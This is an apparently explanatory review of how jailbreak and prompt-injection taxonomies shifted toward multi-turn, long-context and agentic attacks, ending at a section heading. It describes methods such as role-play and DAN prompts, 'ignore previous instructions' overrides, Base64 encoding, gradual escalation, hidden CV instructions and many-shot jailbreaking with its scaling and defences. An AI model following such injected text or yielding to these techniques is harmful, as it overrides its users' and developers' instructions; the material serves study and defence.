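# How jailbreak taxonomies changed as attacks moved to multi-turn, long-context and agentic settings

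## What is a jailbreak taxonomy, and what would it mean for one to drift?

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and researchers soon started sorting them. A jailbreak taxonomy is a set of categories for these attacks and a rule for deciding which category each attack belongs in. Testers use taxonomies to check that they have not missed a whole type of attack, and developers use them to state which attacks a defence covers.

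*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reviews 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for attacks on language models, with 1,488 categories between them. The schemes disagree with one another, and they have also changed over time. Those from 2022 and 2023 mostly describe single messages that a person types into a chatbot. More recent ones emphasize very long prompts, conversations that gradually move towards a forbidden request, instructions planted in documents, and attacks that work through software tools. Taxonomy drift is this kind of change in a field's attack categories, in their relative weight, or in the principle by which researchers sort them.

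### Refusal, context and agents

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The model learns only a tendency to refuse, and unless the developer adds a separate filter, nothing checks each answer against a list of rules. An oddly worded request may therefore get an answer when the plain version would get a refusal.

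*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early and precise definition of a jailbreak. The attacker takes a prompt P that the model should refuse and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P and fails if the model refuses. The researchers marked any other response as unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy because they were studying whether the model still refused.

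They also stated a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can see, control and want. Their attacker uses a chat interface and cannot see the model's weights, change the application's standing instructions or edit the conversation record, but can read the replies and try again with a different P′.

A model's context window holds all the text it can take into account at once. In an ordinary chat application, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and sometimes documents that the user has uploaded or the application has fetched. The model processes all of this as one long sequence of tokens (word fragments), and any part of the sequence can in principle affect what the model does next.

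An agent is a model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool call is output that other software carries out, such as a web search or a command to send an email. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes a cycle in which the agent either calls a tool or writes its final answer at each turn. The result of each tool call goes into the context, and the model sees the whole context on its next turn. An agent arranging a meeting might look up a calendar, read an email thread and then send an invitation, with the text of the calendar and the thread now in its context alongside the user's request.

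Some of that incoming text contains instructions the agent should follow. For instance, a website may ask it to enter a code from the user's inbox to finish a booking. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's output would fail at some ordinary tasks.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of attacker text to override the instructions of an application or its user. It works because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's software that asks a model to score each CV against a list of requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

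SQL injection was a similar weakness in older software, where text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers learned to fix it by passing the text in a form that the database can never run as a command. David C points out that language models have no equivalent fix, because the model only predicts the next token.

The injection is direct when the attacker types the text as the user, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page, email or tool output, as with the CV.

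People often mix up jailbreaks and injections. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained in a blog post that others kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *SoK* offers a clean way to tell them apart. A jailbreak is a matter of goal and target, since the attacker wants content that the model's own safety training rules out. An injection is a matter of mechanism, since untrusted text overrides a trusted instruction. Because one definition concerns what the attacker wants and the other concerns how the attack works, a single attack can meet both, or only one:

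- A customer tricks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor. This is an injection only. It breaks the shop's rules, but no developer trains a model to refuse to name a rival shop.
- A user wraps a forbidden request in a role-play and sends it to a bare model with no system prompt. This is a jailbreak only, because there is no application whose instructions the text could override.
- A stranger plants text in a web page, and a model that was summarising the page writes dangerous material instead. This is both.

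*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's goal, but adds that the jailbreaker is typically the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes this a requirement, defining a jailbreak in its glossary as a kind of "direct prompting attack", which is an attack by the system's primary user. Under that definition, the planted web page is an indirect injection, not a jailbreak, even though the model produced the material it was supposed to refuse.

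The definition by goal is more useful for studying change over time. It still counts an attack as a jailbreak when the attack moves from the chat box into a document, so researchers can track the move. Under NIST's wording, the same move would look like one category shrinking while another grew.

### What a taxonomy sorts by

A taxonomy can record at least four separate things about an attack. Construction is how the attacker builds the text, such as by making a false claim of authority or putting the request into code. Delivery is who supplies the text to the model, through which channel, and over how many turns. The goal is what the attacker wants from the model, such as private data or forbidden instructions. The search method is how the attacker came up with the text, whether by hand or with a program that tries many variants and keeps the ones that work.

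Damianakis and Psounis separate these four and sort their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, by construction alone. NIST instead sorts first by the attacker's objective (disrupting the service, corrupting its output, exposing private information or enabling misuse) and then by the capability the attacker needs, such as querying the model or altering a document it will read. Wei and colleagues sort by cause, meaning the weakness in safety training that lets the attack through.

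The choice matters. For example, a company might tell its email assistant never to send meeting notes outside the firm, and someone might try to get the notes forwarded to an outside address. The table below sorts three versions of this attempt by delivery and then by construction. The construction labels come from PIAtlas, which allows an attack to carry several at once, but the table gives only the most distinctive label for each.

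| Version of the attack | Category by delivery | Category by construction |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email asks for the notes and says, in ordinary prose, that a manager has approved it | Indirect injection | Social engineering |
| An outsider's email asks for the notes in text laid out to look like a notice from the system itself | Indirect injection | Structural spoofing |
| An employee types the request into the chat box and says, in ordinary prose, that a manager has approved it | Direct injection | Social engineering |

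A taxonomy by delivery would group the two emails together and separate them from the employee. A taxonomy by construction would group the employee with the first outsider and put the second outsider in a different category. A taxonomy by goal would classify all three as data theft. None of the three is a jailbreak, because safety training does not teach models to refuse to forward meeting notes.

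A single paper can reasonably classify the same attack in two ways. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks extracted from 932 security papers in both a hierarchy of topics and a grid that crosses the attacker's target with the layer of defence the attack gets around. One of these attacks is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated procedure that uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of characters that makes refusal less likely. GCG is under "Attack Generation" in the hierarchy because it is a way of finding attacks, and under safety bypass by obfuscation in the grid because the garbled string it produces gets past input filters.

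GCG also shows how easily a change of vocabulary could be mistaken for drift. Iyer and colleagues found it under 29 different names in 376 papers. Merging aliases and duplicates across the whole collection reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks. A new name is therefore weak evidence of a new attack, and even weaker evidence that a new category is needed.

### Three kinds of drift

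The simplest kind of drift is the addition of a category. Iyer and colleagues kept most of their main headings in line with earlier surveys but added one, Service Disruption, for attacks that make a system slow, expensive or unavailable. They added it because these attacks target the availability of the service rather than the content of its answers. They found 103 distinct attacks that fit the category.

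Adding a category to a taxonomy doesn't show when the attack first appeared, though. NIST's 2025 report already had a heading for attacks on availability, and it described planted text that makes a model do a time-consuming task before answering the user. Because a category that is new to one taxonomy can already exist in another, a claim that the field has gained a category needs support from more than one taxonomy.

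Categories can also stay the same while the share of attacks in each one changes. Iyer and colleagues use "safety bypass" for attacks that succeed through harmful output and "system and tool hijacking" for attacks that need the model to take some action. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, safety bypass fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in their collection, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew in every category, but more slowly in safety bypass than in the others.

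The apparent size of the shift depends on what one counts. Safety bypass still makes up 83.8% of mentions over the whole period, but counting mentions gives an attack more weight each time another paper discusses it. A language model assigned most of the labels, and a different model agreed on the target for 94.5% of a sample of 200 attacks. Errors on that scale are unlikely to explain a fall of 18 points unless nearly all of them ran in one direction. The bigger limitation is that the figures describe what researchers publish rather than how often people use each attack in practice. The collection also comes from a database with no published rule for which papers it includes.

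The deepest kind of drift is a change in a taxonomy's sorting principle or in its unit of analysis, the thing it classifies. The unit might be a message, a conversation, or an agent's whole run on a task. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that earlier taxonomies of prompt injection are inadequate because they classify only the attacker's text. Their example is a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the sentence as content and not send the report, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send it. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a taxonomy that classifies only the text cannot distinguish them.

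Chang and colleagues therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the surrounding system, including which sources the system trusts, which tools it has and what it keeps in memory. The same instruction can then get different labels in different settings. Under a typical policy, an email from outside the organisation is untrusted, but the same email from a colleague is trusted. A defence that only restricts what untrusted text can bring about would not stop the colleague's email.

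This kind of drift makes it difficult to compare results from before and after the change. If a category's share of attacks grows, the old and new percentages still measure the same thing. They no longer do if the unit being classified changes from a sentence to a sentence plus its setting, or if one taxonomy sorts attacks by why they work and its successor sorts them by how they are built. Comparing the two then requires a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of the other, and some categories may have no counterpart.

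The drift in categories has two competing explanations. The first is that taxonomies change with the systems being attacked. This fits the history in *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, a 2025 ICML tutorial, where early jailbreaks sought harmful information and later ones sought to make agents violate privacy or robots do physical harm. The second is that the underlying attack methods are stable even though the lists change. Damianakis and Psounis take this view when they describe attacks through poisoned tools and poisoned memory as "new channels carrying familiar constructions".

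## What did the taxonomies of 2022 and 2023 contain, and why were later categories missing?

The explanations of drift lead to different predictions about the earliest taxonomies. If taxonomies change because the systems do, early ones should lack categories for attacks that nobody could yet carry out. If the methods are stable, early taxonomies should already contain the later categories, perhaps under other names. A category could also be missing because researchers were collecting data in which the attack could not show up, even though people were already using it.

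Six schemes make a reasonable baseline. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the oldest, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, 13 days before ChatGPT's release. They attacked GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many applications then used. The following spring, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on ChatGPT jailbreaks. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, took their categories from linguistics. Wei and colleagues sorted attacks by the weakness in safety training behind them. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, ran a public competition. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered a year of jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and other sources.

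| Scheme | Material | Basis for the categories | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro | Handwritten inputs to GPT-3 | The attacker's goal | Goal hijacking, prompt leaking |
| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts from JailbreakChat | Labelling by three of the authors | Ten patterns in three types: pretending, attention shifting, privilege escalation |
| Rao and colleagues | 55 handmade attacks on four tasks | Level of language, with intent kept separate | Five levels (orthographic, lexical, morpho-syntactic, semantic, pragmatic) and three intents |
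| Wei and colleagues | 30 attack methods, most of their own design | Cause of the failure | Competing objectives, mismatched generalization |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Over 600,000 competition prompts, plus earlier papers | Breaking attacks into component parts | 29 techniques |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 prompts from 14 sources | Similarity of wording | 11 main families, such as "Basic" and "Advanced" |

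### What each scheme counted as a category

In goal hijacking, an attacker gets an application to print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the application to print its hidden instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes both as attackers' objectives. The labels don't indicate how the attacker worded the input or how the input reached the model. Both are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

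Goal hijacking and prompt leaking remained in later taxonomies, but their names and places changed. Rao and colleagues file goal hijacking under performance degradation and prompt leaking under information leakage. Schulhoff and colleagues rename goal hijacking "Target Phrase Generation" and treat it as a kind of harmful information. By August 2024, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses both original names again and adds that either attack can come directly from the user or indirectly from an outside source. That added route of delivery was the substantive change, although anyone comparing only the headings would see categories disappear and return.

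Liu and colleagues used open coding, a method from qualitative research in which people label their material and revise the labels as they go. Three of them began with eight patterns from an existing guide to jailbreaking. They labelled every prompt separately, met to resolve disagreements, then merged some patterns, added others and labelled everything again. Their taxonomy has three types, which differ in how much of the request the attacker disguises. A "pretending" prompt changes the setting but keeps the question, for example by having the model play a character who would answer it. An "attention shifting" prompt also changes the task, for example to translating something or continuing a story. In "privilege escalation", the attacker openly tries to get the model to drop its restrictions.

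The pretending type covered 97.44% of the prompts (76 of 78), compared with 17.96% for privilege escalation and 6.41% for attention shifting. A prompt could belong to more than one type. Because pretending applied to nearly every prompt, it did little to distinguish them, and the ten patterns under these types are more informative.

The figure also reflects who used the website, since JailbreakChat was for users of ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues took four popular jailbreaks from the site and tried each on 32 harmful requests. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on at least half of the requests, and the best worked on 75%. On Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, three never worked and the other worked on 9%. The researchers point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Pretending might have made up a much smaller share of the jailbreaks on a similar site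 for Claude users.

One of the two causes that Wei and colleagues propose is "competing objectives". A safety-trained model has also learned to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, so an attacker can set those aims against refusal. In one such attack, the user tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under this attack, but only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

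"Mismatched generalization" covers requests in a form that the model learned to read during general training but that safety training left out. The standard example is Base64, which encodes data as a string of ordinary characters. Requests encoded this way worked on GPT-4 34% of the time. They almost never worked on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the researchers marked 91% of the replies as unclear, because the model could not read the code. Even within a single 2023 paper, one kind of attack depended on what the system could do, which is good early evidence for the view that taxonomies change as systems change.

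Rao and colleagues distinguish five levels of language that an attack can exploit:

- Orthographic attacks change the script or the encoding, as Base64 does.
- Lexical attacks depend on particular words or strings, including the garbled ones that GCG finds.
- Morpho-syntactic attacks use sentence structure, for instance by leaving a sentence unfinished so that the model completes it.
- Semantic attacks rely on plain meaning, such as an instruction to disregard earlier instructions.
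- Pragmatic attacks rely on context, and include role-play and pleading.

Intent is a separate axis, and one attack can have several labels, so a combination of existing techniques does not need a new category.

The researchers argue that the five levels are exhaustive for any attacker who cannot reach the model's internal parameters. This is hard to dispute, but mainly because every text has spelling, words, grammar, meaning and context, so the claim rules out very little. An instruction counts as a semantic attack whether it is planted in a web page or typed into a chat box. A scheme like this can therefore classify attacks that use any new way of delivering text without anyone having to notice that the delivery is new.

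Schulhoff and colleagues had far more material. Over 2,800 people entered their competition, which set ten challenges that each required making a model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers combined the techniques they saw with those from earlier papers and removed duplicates, such as the trick of splitting a forbidden phrase into pieces for the model to reassemble, which a paper and a Reddit post had given different names. They also recorded which techniques are kinds of others and which are ingredients of others. When they had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts into the finished categories, its labels matched theirs about 75% of the time.

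Shen and colleagues used software to group prompts by how many small edits would turn one into another. They linked the prompts that were similar enough and looked for clusters. This produced 131 clusters, and they studied and named the 11 that had at least nine prompts each. The "Basic" family contains DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who supposedly has no rules, and its close variants. The "Advanced" family adds a fictitious developer mode and an order to ignore previous instructions, and its prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for "Basic".

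These families group prompts by copied text more than by method, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words will probably fall into different families. But the approach is good at showing change over time. "Basic" stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models against it. Jailbreaks also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Attackers were clearly reacting to the system, but they did so by writing longer single messages.

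### How the designs kept later categories out

Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as "a general template used to bypass restrictions". The user inserts a forbidden question into a gap in the template. Visitors to a sharing website can copy such a template and vote on whether it works, and researchers can test it with many different questions. Liu and colleagues combined 78 templates with 40 questions and ran each pairing five times on each of two models, for 31,200 results in total.

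Gradual escalation has no fixed template, because the attacker's next message depends on the model's last reply. Someone who jailbroke ChatGPT over ten messages had no single text to post on JailbreakChat.

Shen and colleagues searched much more widely but had a similar filter. On Reddit, they took posts with tags such as "Jailbreak", used pattern matching to extract prompts from the usual sharing formats, and had two authors review the results. They then clustered the prompts by wording, which favoured texts that many people had copied, and named only clusters with at least nine members. A conversation improvised around one question would have no near-copies, so it would not have appeared in a named cluster.

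The early schemes also shared sources. Shen and colleagues counted only 79 prompts on JailbreakChat, all from February to May 2023, after which the site stopped updating. Liu and colleagues took their whole dataset from the site, and four of the attacks in Wei and colleagues and a small part of the later collection also came from it. These papers' agreement that role-play is important is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

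Wei and colleagues' threat model bars attackers from editing the conversation record, so they cannot forge the model's earlier replies. It does not rule out genuine multi-turn conversations, but the paper defines an attack as a single modified prompt, P′, which leaves little room for them.

The researchers narrowed their test data in the same way. Half of the 32 harmful requests came from transcripts of conversations between a model and red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers rewrote these as standalone prompts, which was sensible for their purpose because they only needed requests that a model ought to refuse. But the rewriting removed the earlier conversation, where escalation happens. The researchers knew of this gap and listed the effectiveness of "multi-round interactions" among their open questions.

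The competition's format was even narrower. Each challenge gave entrants a single slot for their text, which the software inserted into fixed instructions before checking the model's output, and they could not send a second message. Longer entries also scored lower. The score was the challenge's difficulty multiplied by the difference between a large constant and the number of tokens, and it doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Schulhoff and colleagues explain that successful prompts are often very long and that others had suggested length limits as a defence, so they wanted to encourage short attacks that would survive such limits. The scoring rule therefore discouraged the long prompts that later made many-shot prompting work.

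Some entrants still found a use for length. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the target phrase, which spoiled the match, so one team padded its input with thousands of tokens to leave room in the context window for only a five-token reply. Schulhoff and colleagues named this technique Context Overflow. It is practical only when the context window is small.

Context windows were small in nearly all of this research. Open models such as OPT, BLOOM and Vicuna could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo about 4,000, GPT-4 about 8,000 and Claude v1.3 about 9,000. OpenAI also offered a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens, but Rao and colleagues used it to grade other models' answers, not as a target. Anthropic announced a version of Claude with a 100,000-token window on 11 May 2023, five days after Wei and colleagues finished collecting data from Claude v1.3. The jailbreaks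 that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, short enough to fit easily into any of these windows, but hundreds of invented dialogues would not have fitted into most of them.

None of the six studies tested a model that could use tools, either. The models returned text, and a person or a program judged it. Schulhoff and colleagues list "Malicious Action Generation", which includes harmful calls to other software, as one of six things an attacker might want, but they studied it by proxy. They tested whether an attacker could force a model to print an exact phrase, reasoning that the attacker could then also force it to print the exact string that triggers a tool. This reasoning is plausible for software that runs whatever the model prints. It is much weaker for an agent that reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next, because the attacker has to influence a series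 of decisions.

### Were the missing attacks unknown?

Multi-turn attack data was public before the earliest of the six schemes. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 red-team attacks in September 2022 with their paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The attacks targeted models of three sizes and four types, including one type trained to be helpful and harmless. Wei and colleagues later turned the transcripts into standalone prompts.

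The 17 tags that Wei and colleagues carried over from the dataset are types of harm, such as theft or hate speech, so tagging every transcript would not record how the conversations unfolded. The dataset alone does not prove that people were escalating, though, because a red-teamer might ask for something, get a refusal, and ask for something else.

Interviews give better evidence. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski conducted interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked language models. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Interviewees explained how they worked, and the researchers invited them to share their screens and demonstrate. The researchers labelled the 1,603 minutes of recordings with 265 tags, one of which was "escalation".

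Escalation remained when the researchers condensed their tags into a final list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. "Escalating" is a technique under "Persuasion & manipulation", and it means getting the model to agree to a very small part of an argument and then asking for slightly more at every turn. One interviewee had tried this several times with a deliberately absurd goal, a plan for turning the whole world into paper clips. They would start with an ordinary question about how to get more paper clips, then ask for larger and larger quantities. The same person described asking for a harmless forum post and then for a more unpleasant version, which the model would almost always write.

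Inie and colleagues' 28 interviews cannot show how common escalation was, because the study set out to map the range of what people do and mostly avoids counting how many used each technique. The current text of the paper, which dates from December 2024, also connects escalation to research that came after the interviews, so hindsight may have given the technique more prominence than it had at first. But the interviewee's account dates from within about two months of ChatGPT's release, before Liu and colleagues had collected any prompts.

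Inie and colleagues also explain why their list differs from the others. They consider their categories comparable to those of Liu and colleagues, but note that the earlier list was based on finished prompts from one website, not on the strategies of the people who wrote them. They also note that the competition organisers' choice of goal may have influenced the entrants' strategies.

Escalation also appears in an appendix to the competition paper, where Schulhoff and colleagues define "Virtualization" as slowly moving a model into a useful context over several prompts. Entrants with one input slot could not have demonstrated this. The organisers credit Virtualization to a February 2023 security paper by Kang and colleagues. Shen and colleagues use the same name for a family of single messages that set up a fictional world and put the attack inside it. Matching categories by name across the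 two taxonomies would therefore pair a multi-turn attack with a single-turn one.

Many-shot prompting also had a clear precursor. Few-shot prompting is the ordinary practice of showing a model a few worked examples before the real task. Rao and colleagues have a category called "Few-shot Hacking", in which the attacker supplies misleading examples so that the model picks up the wrong task. Their current text is a revision from March 2024, but the category existed by 2023, when Schulhoff and colleagues cited them for a "Few Shot Attack".

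The closest match is one of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested. It shows the model a small dataset of harmful requests with answers, puts the real request last without an answer, and asks the model to continue. GPT-4 complied with 53% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none. The researchers described the attack as a combination of two other techniques rather than a separate category. The attack in Anthropic's many-shot study of April 2024 is nearly the same, except that it uses up to hundreds of examples.

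Several early taxonomies had no category for indirect injection, although their authors had read about it. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the attack, in which someone plants instructions in outside content, and three of the later schemes cite them. Schulhoff and colleagues credit them with a different technique, misspelling words to get past a filter.

Rao and colleagues came closest to including attacks from someone other than the user. Their formal definition of an input covers any text outside the developer's prompt, from "any actor in the system". In some of their tests, they placed the attack after an innocent user's text to imitate someone tampering with a message on its way to the model. But their taxonomy has axes only for linguistic technique and intent, not for delivery, so it could not record whether an attack came from the user or someone else. They filed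 the work of Greshake and colleagues under intent and remarked that it discussed no techniques.

One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues had also considered attacks that work through actions, imagining an application that controls a robot through English instructions and a prompt that makes the robot injure someone. The same interviewee argued that rude output matters little if only the person who provoked it can see it, but becomes a problem when the attack affects others. The robot example was hypothetical, but it anticipates the reasoning behind later categories for agents.

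The table below gives early dates for the four categories that later became prominent. An old forum thread could push any of them back.

| Later category | Early description | Early place in a taxonomy | System feature it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompting | A few examples: Rao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, 2023. Hundreds: Anthropic's study, April 2024 | "Few-shot Hacking" in Rao and colleagues, 2023 (short form only) | A context window long enough for the examples |
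| Multi-turn escalation | Interviews by Inie and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2023 | "Escalating" in Inie and colleagues and "Virtualization" in Schulhoff and colleagues, both 2023 | A conversation that stays in the model's context from turn to turn |
| Indirect injection | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | The same paper; as a route of delivery in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, August 2024 | An application that puts outside text into the context |
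| Tool-mediated attack | The robot example in Inie and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2023 | "Malicious Action Generation" in Schulhoff and colleagues, 2023 | Software that carries out what the model writes |

Of the four, many-shot prompting is the most plausible example of an attack that was not yet possible, because the long version needed bigger context windows. Anyone could already write the short version in early 2023, and two of the six schemes have a category for it.

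ChatGPT could hold a conversation from the day it came out, and within weeks at least some users were escalating their requests over several messages. Liu and colleagues found ten jailbreak patterns but not escalation because they studied a website that stored single messages.

Researchers already knew about indirect injection, but the taxonomies implicitly excluded it by sorting attacks only by wording and intent. Wei and colleagues, however, explicitly excluded forged message histories in their threat model.

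Tool-mediated attacks were impossible against the bare models in these experiments, but Schulhoff and colleagues already cite 2022 work on connecting language models to outside tools. They had a name for the attack and a reason to worry about it, and used a harmless phrase in its place.

Neither explanation of drift fully fits this record. The view that taxonomies follow systems explains the length of many-shot prompts and some of the delay in covering tools, but not why escalation was neglected. The view that methods are stable fits escalation and few-shot attacks, since both were in print by the end of 2023. But each was one entry in a list of around 30, and a tester who relied on the ten patterns from JailbreakChat would have checked for neither. Some of the apparent change in attacks is therefore a change in what researchers collected.

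A later taxonomy can keep a technique but move it to a different category. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a model that screens prompts for other models, has a table of strategies that closely matches Inie and colleagues' table, with a few additions. Inie and colleagues put escalation, which means asking for a little more each time, under rhetoric. Elsewhere, *AprielGuard* lists a "progressive multi-turn chain", which looks a lot like escalation, under "Context Hijacking" in a group of memory-related vulnerabilities.

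## How did long context windows make many-shot prompting a category?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, after several English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that in-context learning also helps with summarizing, arithmetic and many other tasks. Researchers call each example a "shot".

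Many-shot prompting uses in-context learning against safety training. The attacker puts up to hundreds of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study that named the attack, measured how its effect grows with the number of examples.

### Why examples can outweigh safety training

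Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A model's training text contains many kinds of speaker, including some who answer harmful requests. Safety training makes such replies very unlikely at the start of a conversation, but each invented example of compliance is evidence that the conversation involves a speaker who complies.

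Suppose safety training sets the odds of compliance at one to a million, and each example in the prompt doubles them. Five examples would only raise the odds to about one to 31,000, but 20 would make them roughly even. Safety training can lower the starting odds further, but an attacker can offset this by adding more examples.

Arora and colleagues tested this account by comparing Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. The evidence for the Bayesian account is weaker, because its formula fitted the data about as well as three rival curves across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models learn this way.

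Real models also give later examples less weight than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into a similar formula and tested it on small open models with up to 128 examples. The examples were yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath. As examples were added, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula predicted well how many examples it took to make such answers more likely than not. Near that point, a few more examples can change a model's behaviour abruptly, so a safety test that uses slightly fewer may not detect a problem.

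### What the 2024 study found

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, and used Claude 2.0 for most of the detailed experiments. They tried three kinds of task: harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, and harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer with insults.

The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. Its success rate on the harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models.

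The examples did not have to be on the same topic as the final request. When the request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. An attacker could therefore get help with a subject without already having harmful answers about it.

Success rates reveal little when an attack almost never works, so the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular unwanted answer. The results followed a power law:

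**average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K**

- P is the probability of the unwanted answer, and the average is over many requests. Because of the minus sign, a lower value on the left means a more likely answer.
- n is the number of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve, and so how unlikely the answer is when there are few examples.
- α sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate.
- K is the floor that the value approaches as n grows without limit.

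If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. C then determines the line's intercept and α its downward slope.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose C is 16, α is 0.5, K is zero and each example takes up 200 tokens. A 4,000-token window has room for 16 examples and the real request. The formula gives 16 ÷ √16 = 4, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−4), or 1.8%. A 100,000-token window easily holds 256 examples, and the formula then gives 16 ÷ √256 = 1, or a probability of 37%. The constants are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the additional examples. These are typical probabilities for one particular answer, not attack success rates.

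Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones learned faster from examples (a higher α), which made them more vulnerable. Learning on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws, which suggests a shared mechanism. If so, it may be difficult to remove the vulnerability without damaging the useful ability to learn from examples.

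### Defences that move the intercept and defences that change the slope

Developers can use the power law to judge a defence. Raising the intercept means an attacker needs more examples, while flattening the slope makes each additional example less useful. The table continues the invented case with one defence that doubles C and another that halves α.

| Case | Probability with 16 examples | Probability with 256 examples | Examples needed for 37% |
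|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (C = 16, α = 0.5) | 1.8% | 37% | 256 (about 51,000 tokens) |
| Higher intercept (C = 32, α = 0.5) | 0.03% | 14% | 1,024 (about 205,000 tokens) |
| Flatter slope (C = 16, α = 0.25) | 0.03% | 1.8% | 65,536 (about 13 million tokens) |

With 16 examples, the two defences look identical. The first would also hold in a 100,000-token window but would fail once the developer released a model with a million-token window.

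Every form of training that Anil and colleagues tried raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. This was true of ordinary safety training, whether it used example answers or reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones). It was also true of training models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. Attackers can also undo some of the gain by combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept again.

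Changing the prompt worked better in one test with 205 examples, where putting a warning before and after the incoming text reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding demonstrations of refusal reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues reported these results as success rates, not as changes to the slope, and left open how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate uses.

Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope by training the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed that the company hosting the model would strip out the special markers that show who is speaking, so an attacker would have to use imitations. They therefore included imitation markers in their training examples, and they think this is why their result differs from the earlier one.

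The training worked well at the lengths tested. With 48 examples designed to elicit insults, two AI judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after training. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But the prompts had to fit within 8,192 tokens, and on one set of harmful requests the slope did not flatten completely. The researchers estimated that the attack would start working there at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is a modest length for a current model.

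### Is it the number of examples, their content or the length?

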